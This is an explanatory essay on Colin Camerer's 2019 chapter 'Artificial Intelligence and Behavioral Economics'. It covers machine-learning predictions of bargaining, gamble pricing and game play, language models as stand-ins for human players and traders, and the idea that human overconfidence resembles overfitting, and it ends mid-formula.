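# Colin Camerer's "Artificial Intelligence and Behavioral Economics" (NBER, 2019)

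## What is Camerer's chapter, and what does a reader need to know first?

*Artificial Intelligence and Behavioral Economics* (2019) is a book chapter by Colin Camerer, an economist at the California Institute of Technology. Behavioral economics is the study of how limits on people's computation, willpower and self-interest affect their economic choices. Camerer focuses on machine learning, the part of artificial intelligence in which an algorithm fits a prediction rule to data. He makes three proposals, which he calls "highly speculative", about how the two fields may meet. The first is that researchers can use machine learning to find new variables that affect what people choose, for example when they bargain or take risks. The second is that some common errors of human judgment resemble the errors of machine learning done badly. The third is that firms' use of AI, for example to recommend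 films or set prices, can both make up for human limits and exploit them, so economists need to study it.

Camerer received a doctorate from the University of Chicago in 1981 and joined Caltech in 1994, according to Caltech's biography, *Colin Camerer*. The dissertation was about the validity of expert judgment, and the chapter's argument about human error returns to that subject. Camerer's later reputation rests largely on experiments in which people play simple games for money, and on neuroeconomics, the use of neuroscience's ideas and methods to study economic decisions. The game experiments led to the cognitive hierarchy model, in which each player reasons a limited number of steps and assumes that others reason fewer. Before the chapter appeared, the Camerer Group, Camerer's laboratory at Caltech, had also used machine learning, for instance to identify the brain areas whose activity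 predicts how much people like a consumer product.

Camerer uses "AI" and "machine learning" interchangeably, though he grants that AI is the broader term. The methods in the chapter are regressions, decision trees and neural networks, mostly fitted to data from experiments. The chapter does not cover large language models. In August 2025, Camerer's group described work in which language models traded in experimental asset markets. Human traders in these markets often push prices far above what the asset is worth, but the group found that the models did not create such bubbles.

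### The conference and the book

The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organization, held its first conference on the economics of AI in Toronto on 13 and 14 September 2017. The organizers, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, reprint part of their invitation in the *Introduction* to the resulting book. They asked guests to imagine that leading economists had met in 1995, when the internet was about to transform whole industries, and had planned the research this would require. Thirty economists would now do the same for AI, looking 20 years ahead. The organizers wanted open questions more than finished papers, and they left speakers free to speculate.

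The chapter reports no new experiments. Camerer illustrates each proposal with studies that he or others had written up elsewhere, and he offers a research program for the claim about human judgment that nobody had yet carried out.

The program for NBER's 2017 conference, *Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, lists Camerer as the first speaker on the second morning, with a talk titled "Behavioural Economics" and Daniel Kahneman as discussant. Kahneman, a Princeton psychologist, had won the 2002 Nobel Prize in economics for work on judgment and choice, much of it done with Amos Tversky. Behavioral economics was built on that work. The book, *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, came out in May 2019. Camerer's chapter, number 24, is the last full one and belongs to a group on how AI will change economic research. Kahneman's reply closes the volume.

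Kahneman's reply, *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and Behavioral Economics"* (2019), fills three printed pages, which he describes as a "slightly edited version" of his spoken remarks. Only the opening paragraphs deal with Camerer. In them, Kahneman welcomes the search for new variables and doubts that human overconfidence arises the way it does in software, but he does not mention recommendations or prices. Most of the rest is about whether AI will come to do everything people do. Gans wrote at the time, in Digitopoly's *Kahneman on AI versus Humans* (2017), that Kahneman "ended up spending much of his time" on that question.

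The economist Brad DeLong posted a rough transcript of the talk as Equitable Growth's *Must-Watch*. It confirms that the editing was light, though one edit changes the meaning. In print, Kahneman proposes using AI to build a program that observes a person's choices and then chooses better than the person does. In the transcript, he says such a program is possible "even without AI". The spoken wording fits the evidence that follows better, because that evidence concerns a simple equation.

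### From draft to print

In a draft from 7 September 2017, a week before the talk, Camerer (2017, *Artificial intelligence and behavioral economics*) presents "2-1/2 highly speculative ideas". He counts AI's effect on consumers as half an idea because it is short. He also apologizes for haste and for not being an expert on AI, and the conclusion reads only "TBA". His slides for the talk (Camerer, 2017, *AI and behavioral economics*) cover two ideas and omit the one about consumers.

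In the published chapter, Camerer counts three. But the consumer section had grown by only a few sentences and still fills less than two of about eighteen pages, so the new number doesn't show that he had worked this part out as fully as the others. The larger addition is a discussion of research that uses machine learning to predict how people play games. The draft has only a footnote reminding Camerer to add it. The slides already include it, and in print it runs to several pages, although the published introduction still mentions "two examples" of the search for variables and the chapter now has three.

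Camerer also strengthened some claims between the draft and the chapter. In the draft, he calls machine learning with many variables "a potentially useful approach" to behavioral economics; in the chapter, he calls it "an ideal way to do behavioral economics". He first wrote that overconfidence "could be" the result of using too many predictors, then changed this to "my hypothesis". But he cut his most literal comparison of minds to algorithms, a sentence in the introduction saying that people think as if they were running machine learning algorithms and doing a mediocre job of it. That sentence was also the most exposed to Kahneman's doubt, though the printed text doesn't link the cut to Kahneman's remarks.

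The abstract of *Artificial Intelligence and Behavioral Economics* (Camerer, 2018) on NBER's website matches neither version very well. Camerer begins it with the old finding that simple statistical models often predict better than experts, then offers to discuss how machine learning in large data sets can help discover "behavioral types", groups of people who differ in how they choose. The phrase never occurs in the printed chapter. The closest passages are one on fitting a separate model of risk-taking to each person and another on players who reason to different depths, but neither passage has an algorithm that discovers the groups. The chapter doesn't provide a method for sorting people into types.

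### Two definitions of behavioral economics

Camerer first gives the usual definition of behavioral economics, as the study of natural limits on computation, willpower and self-interest, and what those limits imply for markets and policy. He then defines it as open-mindedness about which variables influence economic choices, and he bases his case for machine learning on this second definition.

In its simplest form, textbook economic theory treats a person as getting the most satisfaction available within given constraints, so it uses only three kinds of variable: prices, information and constraints. For someone deciding whether to join a gym, these are the fee, what the person knows about the gym, and the money and free hours available. A behavioral economist would add a few more. The person might compare the fee with last year's instead of judging it by itself (reference-dependence), or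 find it cheap because the price list also shows a much more expensive membership (a menu effect). Each addition comes from a theory, often one borrowed from psychology or another neighboring science.

Camerer argues that if the aim is to find out what predicts choice, any measurable variable is a candidate, even if no theory suggests it. Examples include hand movements while choosing, heart rate, mood, personality and genes. But with hundreds of candidates, a researcher cannot weigh each one by judgment, and ordinary statistical methods break down, as the arithmetic in the next part of this section shows. Machine learning algorithms are designed to take in a long list of variables and keep the ones that predict choice.

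Camerer sees two advantages in working this way. First, researchers can treat a simple theory as a hypothesis that a few variables provide most of the predictive power, and test it against the long list of variables. Second, if the long list predicts better than the theory, the gap gives what Camerer calls a "plausible upper bound" on how much predictable behavior is left for theorists to explain. The bound is plausible rather than certain because the gap depends on which variables researchers recorded, how many cases they had and which algorithm they used, and better measurement could widen it.

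The open-minded definition no longer specifies what behavioral economics is about, a drawback Camerer does not dwell on. A shop that predicts umbrella sales from the weather forecast is being open-minded about variables, but it learns nothing about the limits of the human mind. A variable can also predict an outcome without causing it. The economist Susan Athey, whom Agrawal and colleagues quote, holds that machine learning adds little to the question of when data can identify a causal effect. Camerer partly concedes the point when he notes that the variables of special interest for policy are those that people, firms and governments can control.

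### Features, overfitting and regularization

In machine learning, a *feature* is any variable used as an input to a prediction rule. The researcher randomly divides the cases into a *training set*, which the algorithm uses to fit the rule, and a *test set*, which is held back until the rule is finished. A study of risky choices that Camerer describes used 70 percent of the cases for training and 30 percent for testing. Researchers judge the rule by its accuracy on the test set, because a rule can do well on the training set by fitting chance patterns in those particular cases. This is called *overfitting*, and it makes the rule less accurate on new data.

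How bad it gets can be worked out exactly in a simple case. Suppose there are *n* cases and *p* features, and that every feature is pure noise, with no connection to the outcome. An ordinary regression, which picks the weights that make the squared errors in the training set as small as possible, will find some pattern anyway. The usual measure of fit is R-squared, the share of the variation in the outcome that the rule accounts for. Its expected value in the training set is

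p / (n − 1)

Subtracting the average leaves *n* − 1 independent directions in which the outcomes of *n* cases can vary. A regression on *p* features can match the outcomes perfectly along *p* of those directions. Because the features are noise, those *p* directions hold, on average, *p*/(*n* − 1) of the variation.

With 10 useless features and 21 cases, the expected R-squared is 10/20, or 0.5. The rule seems to explain half the variation in outcomes, but it has no power to predict the next case. If the features follow a normal distribution, its expected squared error on a new case is 19/9, or about 2.1, times that of guessing the training-set average. With 20 useless features, the rule would fit the 21 cases perfectly. More data reduces this problem. With 1,001 cases, the same ten features yield an expected R-squared of only 0.01, but experiments on people seldom have that many cases for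 each variable when the list of variables is as long as Camerer wants.

The other cure is *regularization*, which means penalizing a model's complexity while fitting it, so that weak features get little or no weight. The form that matters most in the chapter is the LASSO (short for "least absolute shrinkage and selection operator"). Write *yᵢ* for the outcome in case *i*, *xᵢⱼ* for the value of feature *j* in that case, and *bⱼ* for the weight on the feature. The LASSO chooses the weights that minimize

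Σᵢ (yᵢ − b₀ − Σⱼ bⱼxᵢⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ |bⱼ|

The first term is the sum of squared errors. The second is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, multiplied by a number λ that sets how severe the penalty is. At λ = 0, only the first term remains, which gives ordinary regression. As λ rises, a feature has to reduce the errors by more to get a nonzero weight. Researchers normally put the features on a common scale first so that the penalty applies equally to all of them.

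A close relative, ridge regression, penalizes the squares of the weights instead. For a single feature scaled so that its squared values sum to one, with λ set at 1, ridge regression halves the weight that ordinary regression would give, so 0.4 becomes 0.2. The LASSO subtracts half of λ from the weight's size and stops at zero, so a feature with a weight of 0.4 drops out, while a weight of 2 becomes 1.5. Ridge regression keeps every feature but shrinks the weights, whereas the LASSO keeps only a few features. Statisticians call a rule with few nonzero weights *sparse*, and Camerer's account of human judgment depends on the idea that people dislike sparse rules.

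Researchers can use the training data to choose λ. A common method is to divide the training set into ten parts, fit the rule on nine, measure the error on the tenth, and repeat until each part has been held out once. The researcher does this for many values of λ and keeps one with a low average error. In the example of the ten useless features, a large enough λ sets every weight to zero and leaves the plain average as the prediction, which is the right answer.

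The short list still needs careful reading. The penalty shrinks the weights of all features, including those that matter, so the surviving weights understate real effects. When two features carry nearly the same information, the LASSO tends to keep one and drop the other, and a slightly different sample could reverse the choice. A feature on the list helped to predict the outcome, but it may be a proxy for something the algorithm discarded or nobody measured.

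## Can machine learning predict human choices better than economic theory?

Camerer illustrates the search for new variables with experiments on bargaining, gambles and simple games. In bargaining, machine learning clearly improved on predictions from theory's own variable alone. It predicted as well as theory on gambles and slightly better in games. Later researchers have found problems where theory does much worse than in these experiments. They have also found that which of two rules is more accurate often changes from one setting to the next.

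### Bargaining over a hidden amount

Camerer, Nave and Smith (2019), in *Dynamic Unstructured Bargaining with Private Information*, paid 110 people at Caltech and UCLA to bargain in pairs. In each of 120 rounds, a computer drew a whole-dollar amount from $1 to $6, all equally likely, and showed it to only one player. The pair then bargained over how much the uninformed player would get, without talking, by moving cursors along a line of dollar values. Both chose an opening position without seeing the other's, and then had ten seconds to bring the cursors together. If they failed, as they did in 39 percent of rounds, neither earned anything.

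Game theory uses only the amount being divided, not the players' cursor movements, to predict how often bargaining will fail. The informed player gains by acting as if the amount were smaller, unless smaller amounts lead to failure more often. Suppose that pairs who agree always split equally, and that $6 rounds always end in agreement. An honest player with $6 to divide keeps $3. By acting as if the amount were $5, the same player would hand over $2.50 and keep $3.50, so the bluff gains nothing if $5 rounds end in agreement six times out of seven (3.50 × 6/7 = 3). Repeating this reasoning for each smaller amount gives agreement rates that fall in equal steps from 100 percent at $6 to 2/7 (29 percent) at $1. The observed rates also fell with the amount, but less steeply, from 81 percent at $6 to 42 percent at $1, and 19 percent of $6 rounds failed where the theory predicts no failures.

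The computer also recorded the positions of both cursors every 25 milliseconds. The researchers turned these records into 34 features, such as the distance between the cursors, the time since anyone last moved and which player moved first. They fitted a LASSO to seven of the eight sessions, used it to predict failures in the eighth, and repeated this until they had predicted every session. They scored each model by the chance that it rated a randomly chosen failed round as riskier than a randomly chosen successful one, so random guessing would score 0.5. After the first two seconds of bargaining, the cursor features alone predicted failure about as well as the amount alone. The two together predicted it better than the amount alone at every point, but the best models scored only about 0.75.

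The cursors can replace the hidden amount as a predictor, which is useful because an outsider, such as a mediator, can often watch people haggle without knowing what is at stake. Some of the predictive features are obvious, like a wide gap between the cursors, but others are less so. Opening positions still helped to predict the outcome near the deadline, and a generous late offer worked better after a stingy opening, as it would if people judged offers against earlier ones. Camerer and colleagues warn against reading these patterns as causes. They also compare the cursors with the amount in a fitted regression, not with the exact rates that theory predicts. The comparison therefore supports the claim that theory leaves out useful variables, but it doesn't measure how much worse the theory itself predicts. Camerer, Chen and colleagues (2022) report in *Using Machine Learning to Understand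 Bargaining Experiments* that their findings replicate the earlier results.

### Putting a price on gambles

The second case compares predictions from a very long list of features with those from a very short theory. Peysakhovich and Naecker (2017), in *Using methods from machine learning to evaluate behavioral models of choice*, asked people how much they would pay for randomly generated gambles. Camerer describes the part with known probabilities, in which 315 online participants each priced ten gambles. Each gamble paid one of two sums of money or nothing.

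The theory was a simple form of prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky introduced in 1979. It values a gamble with prizes *x* and *y* as

w(pₓ) · u(x) + w(p_y) · u(y)

The function *u* turns money into satisfaction, usually with diminishing returns, and *w* turns the stated probability into the weight a person gives it. If *w* leaves probabilities unchanged, the formula is ordinary expected utility. People tend to overweight small probabilities. One common version of *w* is p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ). With γ at 0.6, a 5 percent chance gets a weight of about 15 percent, and a 95 percent chance gets about 85 percent. The version in this contest had two parameters, one for the curve of *u* and one for *w*.

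Peysakhovich and Naecker fitted LASSO and ridge regressions to 175 features of each gamble. They started with the two prizes and three probabilities, then added the square of each to get 10 variables. The other 165 features were the 45 products of two different variables and the 120 products of three.

On the test set, prospect theory and the two regressions had nearly identical squared error. Fitting separate parameters for each person made far more difference than the choice of method. It cut the error by about half, and prospect theory and ridge regression were again about equal.

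Peysakhovich and Naecker meant the algorithms to provide the upper bound on predictive accuracy that Camerer wants, and by that standard the two-parameter theory captured nearly everything that could be predicted. But the bound may be too low. Camerer notes that the 175 features do not include the theory as a special case, because no sum of *x* and *x*² exactly matches a curve such as *x* to the power 0.7. About 2,200 training responses are also few for 175 features, and with more data the algorithms might have predicted better than the theory.

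The chapter omits Peysakhovich and Naecker's results for gambles with unknown probabilities, which economists call ambiguity. For these gambles, two of the most widely studied theories could not compete with machine learning. Comparing theories with machine learning thus revealed little left to discover about known risks but a real gap in theories of ambiguity, so the study supports Camerer's program more strongly than the tie on known risks alone suggests.

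The results of later comparisons also depend on the task. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, reviews several in which theory does almost as well as the algorithms at predicting how people price gambles with two or three outcomes. Theory does much worse than the algorithms at predicting how a group's choices will divide between two gambles. Fudenberg and Puri (2021), in *Evaluating and Extending Theories of Choice Under Risk*, varied the number of outcomes. In the 2023 version of their paper, the best theory combined prospect theory with a dislike of gambles that have many outcomes, and it predicted almost as well as machine learning.

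Researchers can also build theory into the algorithm's inputs. In *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning*, Plonsky, Apel and colleagues used the insights of a behavioral model as features. Their hybrid won an open competition to predict choices and beat deep learning on large data sets. Liang describes an earlier test, from 2017, in which adding simple features, such as the difference between two gambles' average payoffs, cut an algorithm's squared error by over 70 percent. Adding features from psychology cut the remaining error by 37 percent. The algorithm could in principle have built all of these features from the prizes and probabilities it already had, but with limited data it did better when researchers supplied them.

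### First moves in unfamiliar games

Camerer's third case is predicting what people do the first time they see a game in which two players simultaneously pick one of three strategies each, and the pair of choices determines both payoffs. The standard prediction, Nash equilibrium, assumes that each player chooses the best reply to what the other will actually do. This requires players to forecast each other's choices correctly, which beginners rarely do.

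The cognitive hierarchy model, which Camerer, Ho and Chong published in 2004, replaces correct forecasts with limited ones. Level-0 players choose at random. Level-1 players choose the best reply to random play. Level-2 players reply to a mixture of levels 0 and 1, and so on upward. The share of players at level *k* follows a Poisson distribution:

f(k) = e^(−τ) τ^k / k!

The single parameter τ is the average number of steps of reasoning. At τ = 1.5, a typical value in earlier experiments, 22 percent of players are at level 0, 33 percent at level 1 and 25 percent at level 2. A level-2 player assumes that all opponents reason less deeply, and so expects 40 percent of them to choose at random and 60 percent to be at level 1.

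In a 2017 draft that Camerer cites, Drew Fudenberg and Annie Liang compared this model with algorithms. They described each strategy by 88 features, such as whether it belongs to a Nash equilibrium, and fitted decision trees, which predict through a short series of tests on the features. On data from older laboratory games, the best tree with two branching points was the level-1 rule that theorists already had, and it mispredicted 38.4 percent of choices. With five branching points, the error fell only to 36.5 percent.

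Fudenberg and Liang also collected choices in 200 new games with random payoffs. To compare the methods, they used *completeness*, the share of the achievable reduction in error that a model attains:

completeness = (naive error − model's error) / (naive error − best possible error)

The naive error is 0.6667 because guessing one of three strategies at random is wrong two times in three. The best possible error, 0.2869, is well above zero because people choose differently in the same game, so even a forecaster who knew the most popular strategy in every game would miss everyone who chose another. For the cognitive hierarchy model, the calculation is (0.6667 − 0.3159) / (0.6667 − 0.2869) = 0.924.

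| Prediction rule | Share of choices wrong | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 66.7% | 0% |
| Nash equilibrium | 47.2% | 51.2% |
| Cognitive hierarchy model | 31.6% | 92.4% |
| Machine-learned rule from game features | 29.8% | 97.0% |
| Best possible | 28.7% | 100% |

The printed chapter swaps the completeness values in the top and bottom rows, so random guessing appears as complete and the best possible rule as zero.

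Camerer calls the machine-learned rule "almost perfect", but its lead over the cognitive hierarchy model is 1.75 percentage points, less than the 2.17 points of uncertainty reported for that model's error rate. It is safer to conclude that both come close to the limit of predictive accuracy in games of this kind. Camerer grants that the cognitive hierarchy model did less well in Fudenberg and Liang's other analyses. He also cites neural networks by Hartford, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) that often predicted better than the cognitive hierarchy model on six older data sets. Some of those networks did well without any layers for reasoning about an opponent.

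Error rates also don't measure how much a prediction is worth. In the 2004 paper, Camerer, Ho and Chong calculated how much more players would have earned by following each theory's forecasts. Nash equilibrium forecasts would have raised earnings very little in any of the five data sets. The cognitive hierarchy model's forecasts would have produced some of the possible gain in three data sets and more than half of it in the other two.

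### From better predictions to better theories

Kahneman called the search for variables "a lovely idea" and hoped that machine learning would be "a source of hypotheses". He complained that his fellow psychologists count a theory as confirmed when its effect is statistically significant, even if it explains very little of how people differ, and treat everything left over as noise. An algorithm can search that remainder for patterns. He expected it to find "much more than your theory is designed to explain", though he doubted that every new signal would be interesting.

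For choices involving known risks, the algorithms found nothing of the kind and predicted only as well as Kahneman's own theory. His hope fits the results from the games better. Liang recounts that she and Fudenberg picked out the games in which the algorithm predicted correctly and the level-1 rule did not. In each of them, people had chosen as if they disliked risk, which the level-1 rule can't capture because it assumes that players maximize their average payoff. With one added parameter for risk aversion, the rule predicted as well as the algorithm on the existing data, and it continued to predict well in later experiments, including one from 2022.

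A starker case is a theory of learning that Camerer developed with Teck-Hua Ho. Hirasawa, Kandori and Matsushita (2022) applied it to a game that people played repeatedly and found it only about 30 percent complete. They checked which features the algorithms relied on and saw that players sorted their actions into two classes and avoided the class they had just used. The theory matched the best algorithm once they added that habit. In both cases the algorithm helped narrow the search, but people had to recognize and name the pattern themselves.

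A theory can also achieve high completeness because it is flexible enough to fit almost any behavior, and then its good fit is little evidence that it describes people correctly. Fudenberg and coauthors proposed a second measure in 2023, *restrictiveness*, to address this. They generate random patterns of behavior, fit the theory to each as closely as possible, and divide its average error by that of a crude baseline. A score of 0 means that the theory can fit anything, and 1 means that it fits random patterns no better than the baseline does. Prospect theory scored 0.28 for gambles with two outcomes, so its success with them may be due in large part to its flexibility. The theory becomes more restrictive as the number of outcomes grows, so the tie in Peysakhovich and Naecker's three-outcome gambles is somewhat better evidence for it.

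Economic theory can predict better than machine learning when the setting changes. Liang reports a test by Andrews and coauthors (2024), who trained models of risky choice on one data set and used them to predict another. Flexible algorithms predicted better within a data set, but economic models did better across data sets when the new data involved different gambles, because the algorithms then had to extrapolate. All three of Camerer's cases split the data randomly into training and test sets, or did something close to it. A random split cannot reveal this weakness, since both parts come from the same experiment. Even the bargaining study, which held out whole sessions, kept the same game and the same range of amounts.

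### Language models as stand-ins for people

Researchers can also use language models to predict choices in a new setting. They describe the situation in words and prompt the model to choose, without fitting it to data from that situation.

Manning and Horton (2026), in *General Social Agents*, tested this with OpenAI's GPT-4o. They started from a game in which two players each request between 11 and 20 units of money and receive what they request. A player who requests exactly one unit less than the other also gets a bonus of 20 units. Manning and Horton wrote prompts telling GPT-4o to reason to different depths, then chose the mixture of prompts that best matched a sample of fewer than 200 human answers. They then varied the rules to generate 883,320 games, drew 1,500 at random and recruited 4,500 people to play them, about three per game.

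On average, the tuned model gave 1.48 times as much probability to the choice a person actually made as the cognitive hierarchy model did. The figure was 1.38 against Nash equilibrium, 1.54 against GPT-4o with no special instructions, and only 1.22 against a uniform guess, which gives every option the same chance. The uniform guess therefore beat the cognitive hierarchy model by a factor of about 1.2 and the uninstructed GPT-4o by slightly more. This means the tuned model's advantage over theory was partly due to a weak baseline. Manning and Horton had set the cognitive hierarchy model's τ at 1.5 in advance, since they had no data from the new games to fit it, and they added this comparison after registering their plan. What GPT-4o had learned from its training text did not predict these choices until the researchers added a theory of limited reasoning and some human data.

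Predicting the typical choice is also easier than reproducing the range of choices people make. Liang describes experiments by Mei and coauthors (2024) in which language models' answers in classic games looked highly typical of human answers but varied far less. A model that always gave the most common human answer would do very well on a test of typicality but would be useless for studying disagreement.

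Newer language models can differ from people by playing too well. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared 411 people with four language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5.1, at repeated rock-paper-scissors against simple computer opponents. The strongest models won more often than people did. To find out why, the researchers had another AI system write short programs that predicted each player's next move, with a reward for accuracy and a penalty for complexity. These programs predicted better than existing theories, including an extension of Camerer and Ho's learning model. They were also readable, and showed that the strongest models modeled the opponent in more detail than people did. This is close to what Camerer and Kahneman had hoped for, because the search produced a hypothesis that a person can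 inspect.

Markets are a harder test, because a price bubble depends on how traders respond to one another. In *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025), Camerer's group had language models trade an asset for 30 periods. The asset paid an average dividend of 0.7 per period while cash earned 5 percent, so it was worth 0.7 / 0.05 = 14 throughout. In 19 markets with human traders, the average price typically differed from that value by about 21 units. The typical gap was under 1 unit for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and about 5 for GPT-3.5, the least accurate of the six models. The group concluded that researchers should not use such models to mimic human traders, but it classed three of the six as closest to the human pattern because their prices rose similarly, though much less. One of three markets that mixed all six models produced a noticeable bubble.

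A larger test from April 2026 limits that conclusion to the models and the market that Henning and colleagues used. In *Machine Spirits*, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models in a different experiment, in which six participants forecast an asset's price for 50 periods and higher forecasts push the price up. The asset was worth 60. Five models produced bubbles, three kept the price at or very near 60, and seven did neither. The models that priced the asset correctly, including Gemini 3 Flash, were among the most capable, while many of the weaker ones could not extrapolate a trend well enough to start a bubble. The most humanlike model, Qwen3-14B, was between these groups in capability. Its prices peaked at about 920 on average, compared with 790 for people, but its bubbles grew more than twice as fast and took longer to burst. When the researchers switched off its step-by-step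 reasoning, the bubbles disappeared.

Saxena and colleagues could identify Qwen3-14B as the best substitute only because they had human results to compare it with. In a market that nobody has run with people, a researcher would have to choose among the 15 models without such results, and that choice would largely determine whether a bubble appeared.

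## Is human judgment like machine learning done badly?

In his second proposal, Camerer argues that some of the errors people make when they predict, above all overconfidence, are the errors an algorithm makes when nobody corrects it for overfitting. The idea builds on decades of studies in which simple formulas usually predicted better than experts.

### Formulas against experts

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl collected the 22 studies he could find that compared clinicians' predictions with those of a simple statistical formula. The formula was at least as accurate in every study. Camerer also cites a 2000 meta-analysis by William Grove and colleagues, in which clinicians did better on average in only six of 117 studies. Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan wrote in 1974 that the formulas had turned out to be an upper limit on clinicians' performance, rather than the minimum that researchers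 had expected experienced clinicians to beat.

The usual explanation is that experts know what to look for but are bad at combining what they find. Meehl compared them to a shopper who guesses the total of a full cart by eye instead of letting the clerk add it up. Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) describes a study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features of each, and rated how severe the disease was. Their overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a regression on the recorded features did.

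Dawes's best-known study examined 111 students admitted to the University of Oregon's doctoral program in psychology between 1964 and 1967. In 1969 the faculty rated how well each was doing. Dawes put each student's standard entrance test score, undergraduate grade average and college selectivity on a common scale and added them up. The sum correlated 0.48 with the faculty's ratings, while the admissions committee's ratings correlated only 0.19.

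The comparison is weaker than it looks from those two numbers. The committee's scale had changed from year to year, so Dawes could use only 23 students for its figure. With so few, a correlation of 0.19 is statistically compatible with anything from about −0.24 to 0.56. Also, nobody could observe how rejected applicants would have done. This disadvantages the committee more than the formula, because the committee had already rejected the applicants it thought weakest, so its ratings varied less among the students it admitted. The case against experts rests more on the many similar studies than on this one.

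The study also illustrates overfitting. When Dawes chose the three weights by regression on half the students and tested them on the rest, the correlation was 0.38, lower than the 0.48 with equal weights. (Camerer's chapter calls the 0.48 cross-validated, but in Dawes's paper the cross-validated figure is 0.38.) Dawes's rule of thumb is that regression needs 15 or 20 cases per feature before its weights predict new cases better than equal ones. Regression did much better than equal weights (0.46 to 0.34) in a study of 861 psychiatric patients with 11 test scores each, but slightly worse (0.57 to 0.60) in a study of 90 students with ten features each.

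Camerer reads such results as evidence for sparse rules, but equal weighting keeps all ten features without tuning their weights. This works because moderate changes in weights make little difference. For example, if *X* and *Y* are uncorrelated and equally variable, the scores *X* + 2*Y* and 2*X* + *Y* have a correlation of 0.80. Camerer grants that the old studies had too few variables to show whether a much longer list would have predicted better.

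A sparse rule in Dawes's paper predicts marital happiness from the rate of lovemaking minus the rate of fighting. It correlated 0.40 with happiness among 27 people in Oregon and 0.81 among 28 couples in Texas. The Texas figure may be inflated because the couples rated their happiness after keeping the records. One woman decided to divorce when she saw that she was fighting more often than making love.

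### From too many features to too much confidence

Camerer has never persuaded a graduate admissions committee, at either the University of Pennsylvania or Caltech, to compute statistical ratings, even to screen out applications almost certain to fail. He concludes that people resist basing predictions on only a few variables: "We are born to overfit." But committees may refuse for other reasons. Dawes mentions that people remember striking cases in which intuition beat a formula, and that when a formula predicts poorly, they assume something else must predict better. One dean said "Twice nothing is nothing" to dismiss a formula's correlation of 0.4, compared with the committee's 0.2.

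The hypothesis is that people dislike throwing away information, especially when it is already in front of them, so they give some weight to nearly everything they notice. A rule with that many features fits the cases they remember very well, and they wrongly expect it to fit the next case equally well. On this account, their overconfidence is the gap between the accuracy they expect and the accuracy they get. In the earlier example of ten useless features and 21 cases, the typical error on the training cases is less than half the typical error on new ones, so someone who judged uncertainty from past errors would give a range of likely outcomes less than half as wide as it should be.

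Camerer uses "overconfidence" to mean giving too narrow a range. Psychologists call this overprecision, to distinguish it from overrating one's performance and from overrating oneself relative to others. Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble with Overconfidence*, find that overprecision seems the most persistent of the three, so Camerer has picked the kind that most needs explaining.

Camerer's chief example of people's dislike of sparsity, or relying on only a few predictors, is the short, unstructured job interview, which adds nothing to what test scores and records already predict. He has conducted many such interviews and suspects that interviewers mostly judge whether the candidate belongs to their tribe. But he would have employers collect more information, by filming the interview and adding tasks that resemble the job, and let an algorithm work out which details predict success.

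Camerer also applies this scheme to a distinction that Kahneman and Dan Lovallo drew in 1993 between two ways of forecasting a project. To predict how long a book will take, a writer taking the *inside view* considers the outline, the free weekends and the likely obstacles. A writer taking the *outside view* asks how long similar books took. This leaves out almost everything particular to the new book, so Camerer treats it as a form of regularization that sets the weights of those particulars to zero. A forecaster who took the inside view to the extreme would treat each case as unique and have no past cases to learn from. The outside view still requires deciding which books count as similar. A narrow class contains few cases and a broad one groups cases that really differ, much as a LASSO penalty can be too weak or too strong.

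### More pages, same accuracy

The main evidence for the link with overconfidence is an experiment Stuart Oskamp published in 1965. Eight experienced clinical psychologists and 24 students read about a real person in four installments. The first was three sentences long, and the others, on childhood, schooling and later life, were one and a half to two pages each. After each installment, the readers answered 25 multiple-choice questions about the person's personality. Each question had five options, so guessing would get 20 percent right.

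Between the first installment and the last, accuracy rose by an insignificant amount, from 26 to 28 percent, while confidence rose from 33 to 53 percent. By the end, the readers thought about 13 of their 25 answers were right, but only 7 were. The psychologists were no more accurate than the students.

Camerer compares the added pages to added features and the readers' confidence to training-set accuracy. But Oskamp's readers had only one person's file, with no past cases to learn from and no feedback on their answers. Their training cases might instead be the people they had known before. In his slides for the 2017 talk, Camerer writes of "human training sets", which are limited by a person's life experience. If so, the psychologists had the larger training set and should have predicted better than the undergraduates. Camerer mentions other research in which experience added little accuracy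 but reduced overconfidence, which fits the analogy somewhat better.

The facts in the file may instead be the training cases, with readers building a story to fit them. Each new page then adds data as well as features, and the gap between confidence and accuracy should grow only if the story becomes more complicated faster than the facts accumulate. We can't tell from Oskamp's results whether it did. Accuracy also didn't fall, as it eventually does when an algorithm takes in more and more useless features. The results would have been the same if readers had ignored the extra pages when answering but felt better informed for having read them.

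Camerer proposes a research program that could help answer this question. Researchers would compare people's predictions with an algorithm's, then deliberately run the algorithm badly, for example without correcting for overfitting, and check whether its errors resemble people's. A good version would give people and the algorithm the same past cases with known outcomes and vary only the number of facts per case. If Camerer is right, extra useless facts should help people fit the old cases but make them worse at predicting new ones, and their confidence should rise in line with the improved fit. If confidence rises even when people fit the old cases no better, overfitting cannot be the reason.

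The researchers would also have to choose the impairment in advance. An algorithm can be impaired in so many ways that, if they tried enough of them, one impaired version would probably resemble people by chance.

### Explaining away a mistake

Camerer's other mechanism is that people respond to a failed prediction by adding a feature instead of correcting the belief that caused the error. He imagines a college admissions director who believes that students who play an instrument have good study habits. The director admits a drummer from a punk band, who struggles and drops out. A neural network in training would adjust its weights after this error so that playing music counted for less. The director instead splits the feature in two, deciding that drummers are a bad risk while trusting all other musicians as much as before.

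A second director with the same disappointing student might blame punk instead of drums. Each now has a rule that explains every past case, and each feels wiser. Before the failure, they would have agreed about whether to admit a jazz drummer or a punk guitarist. Now the first would reject the drummer and admit the guitarist, and the second would do the opposite.

Camerer adds that agreement between judges puts a hard upper limit on their accuracy. If two judges' ratings correlate *r* with each other and are equally accurate, neither can correlate with the outcome by more than

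√((1 + r) / 2)

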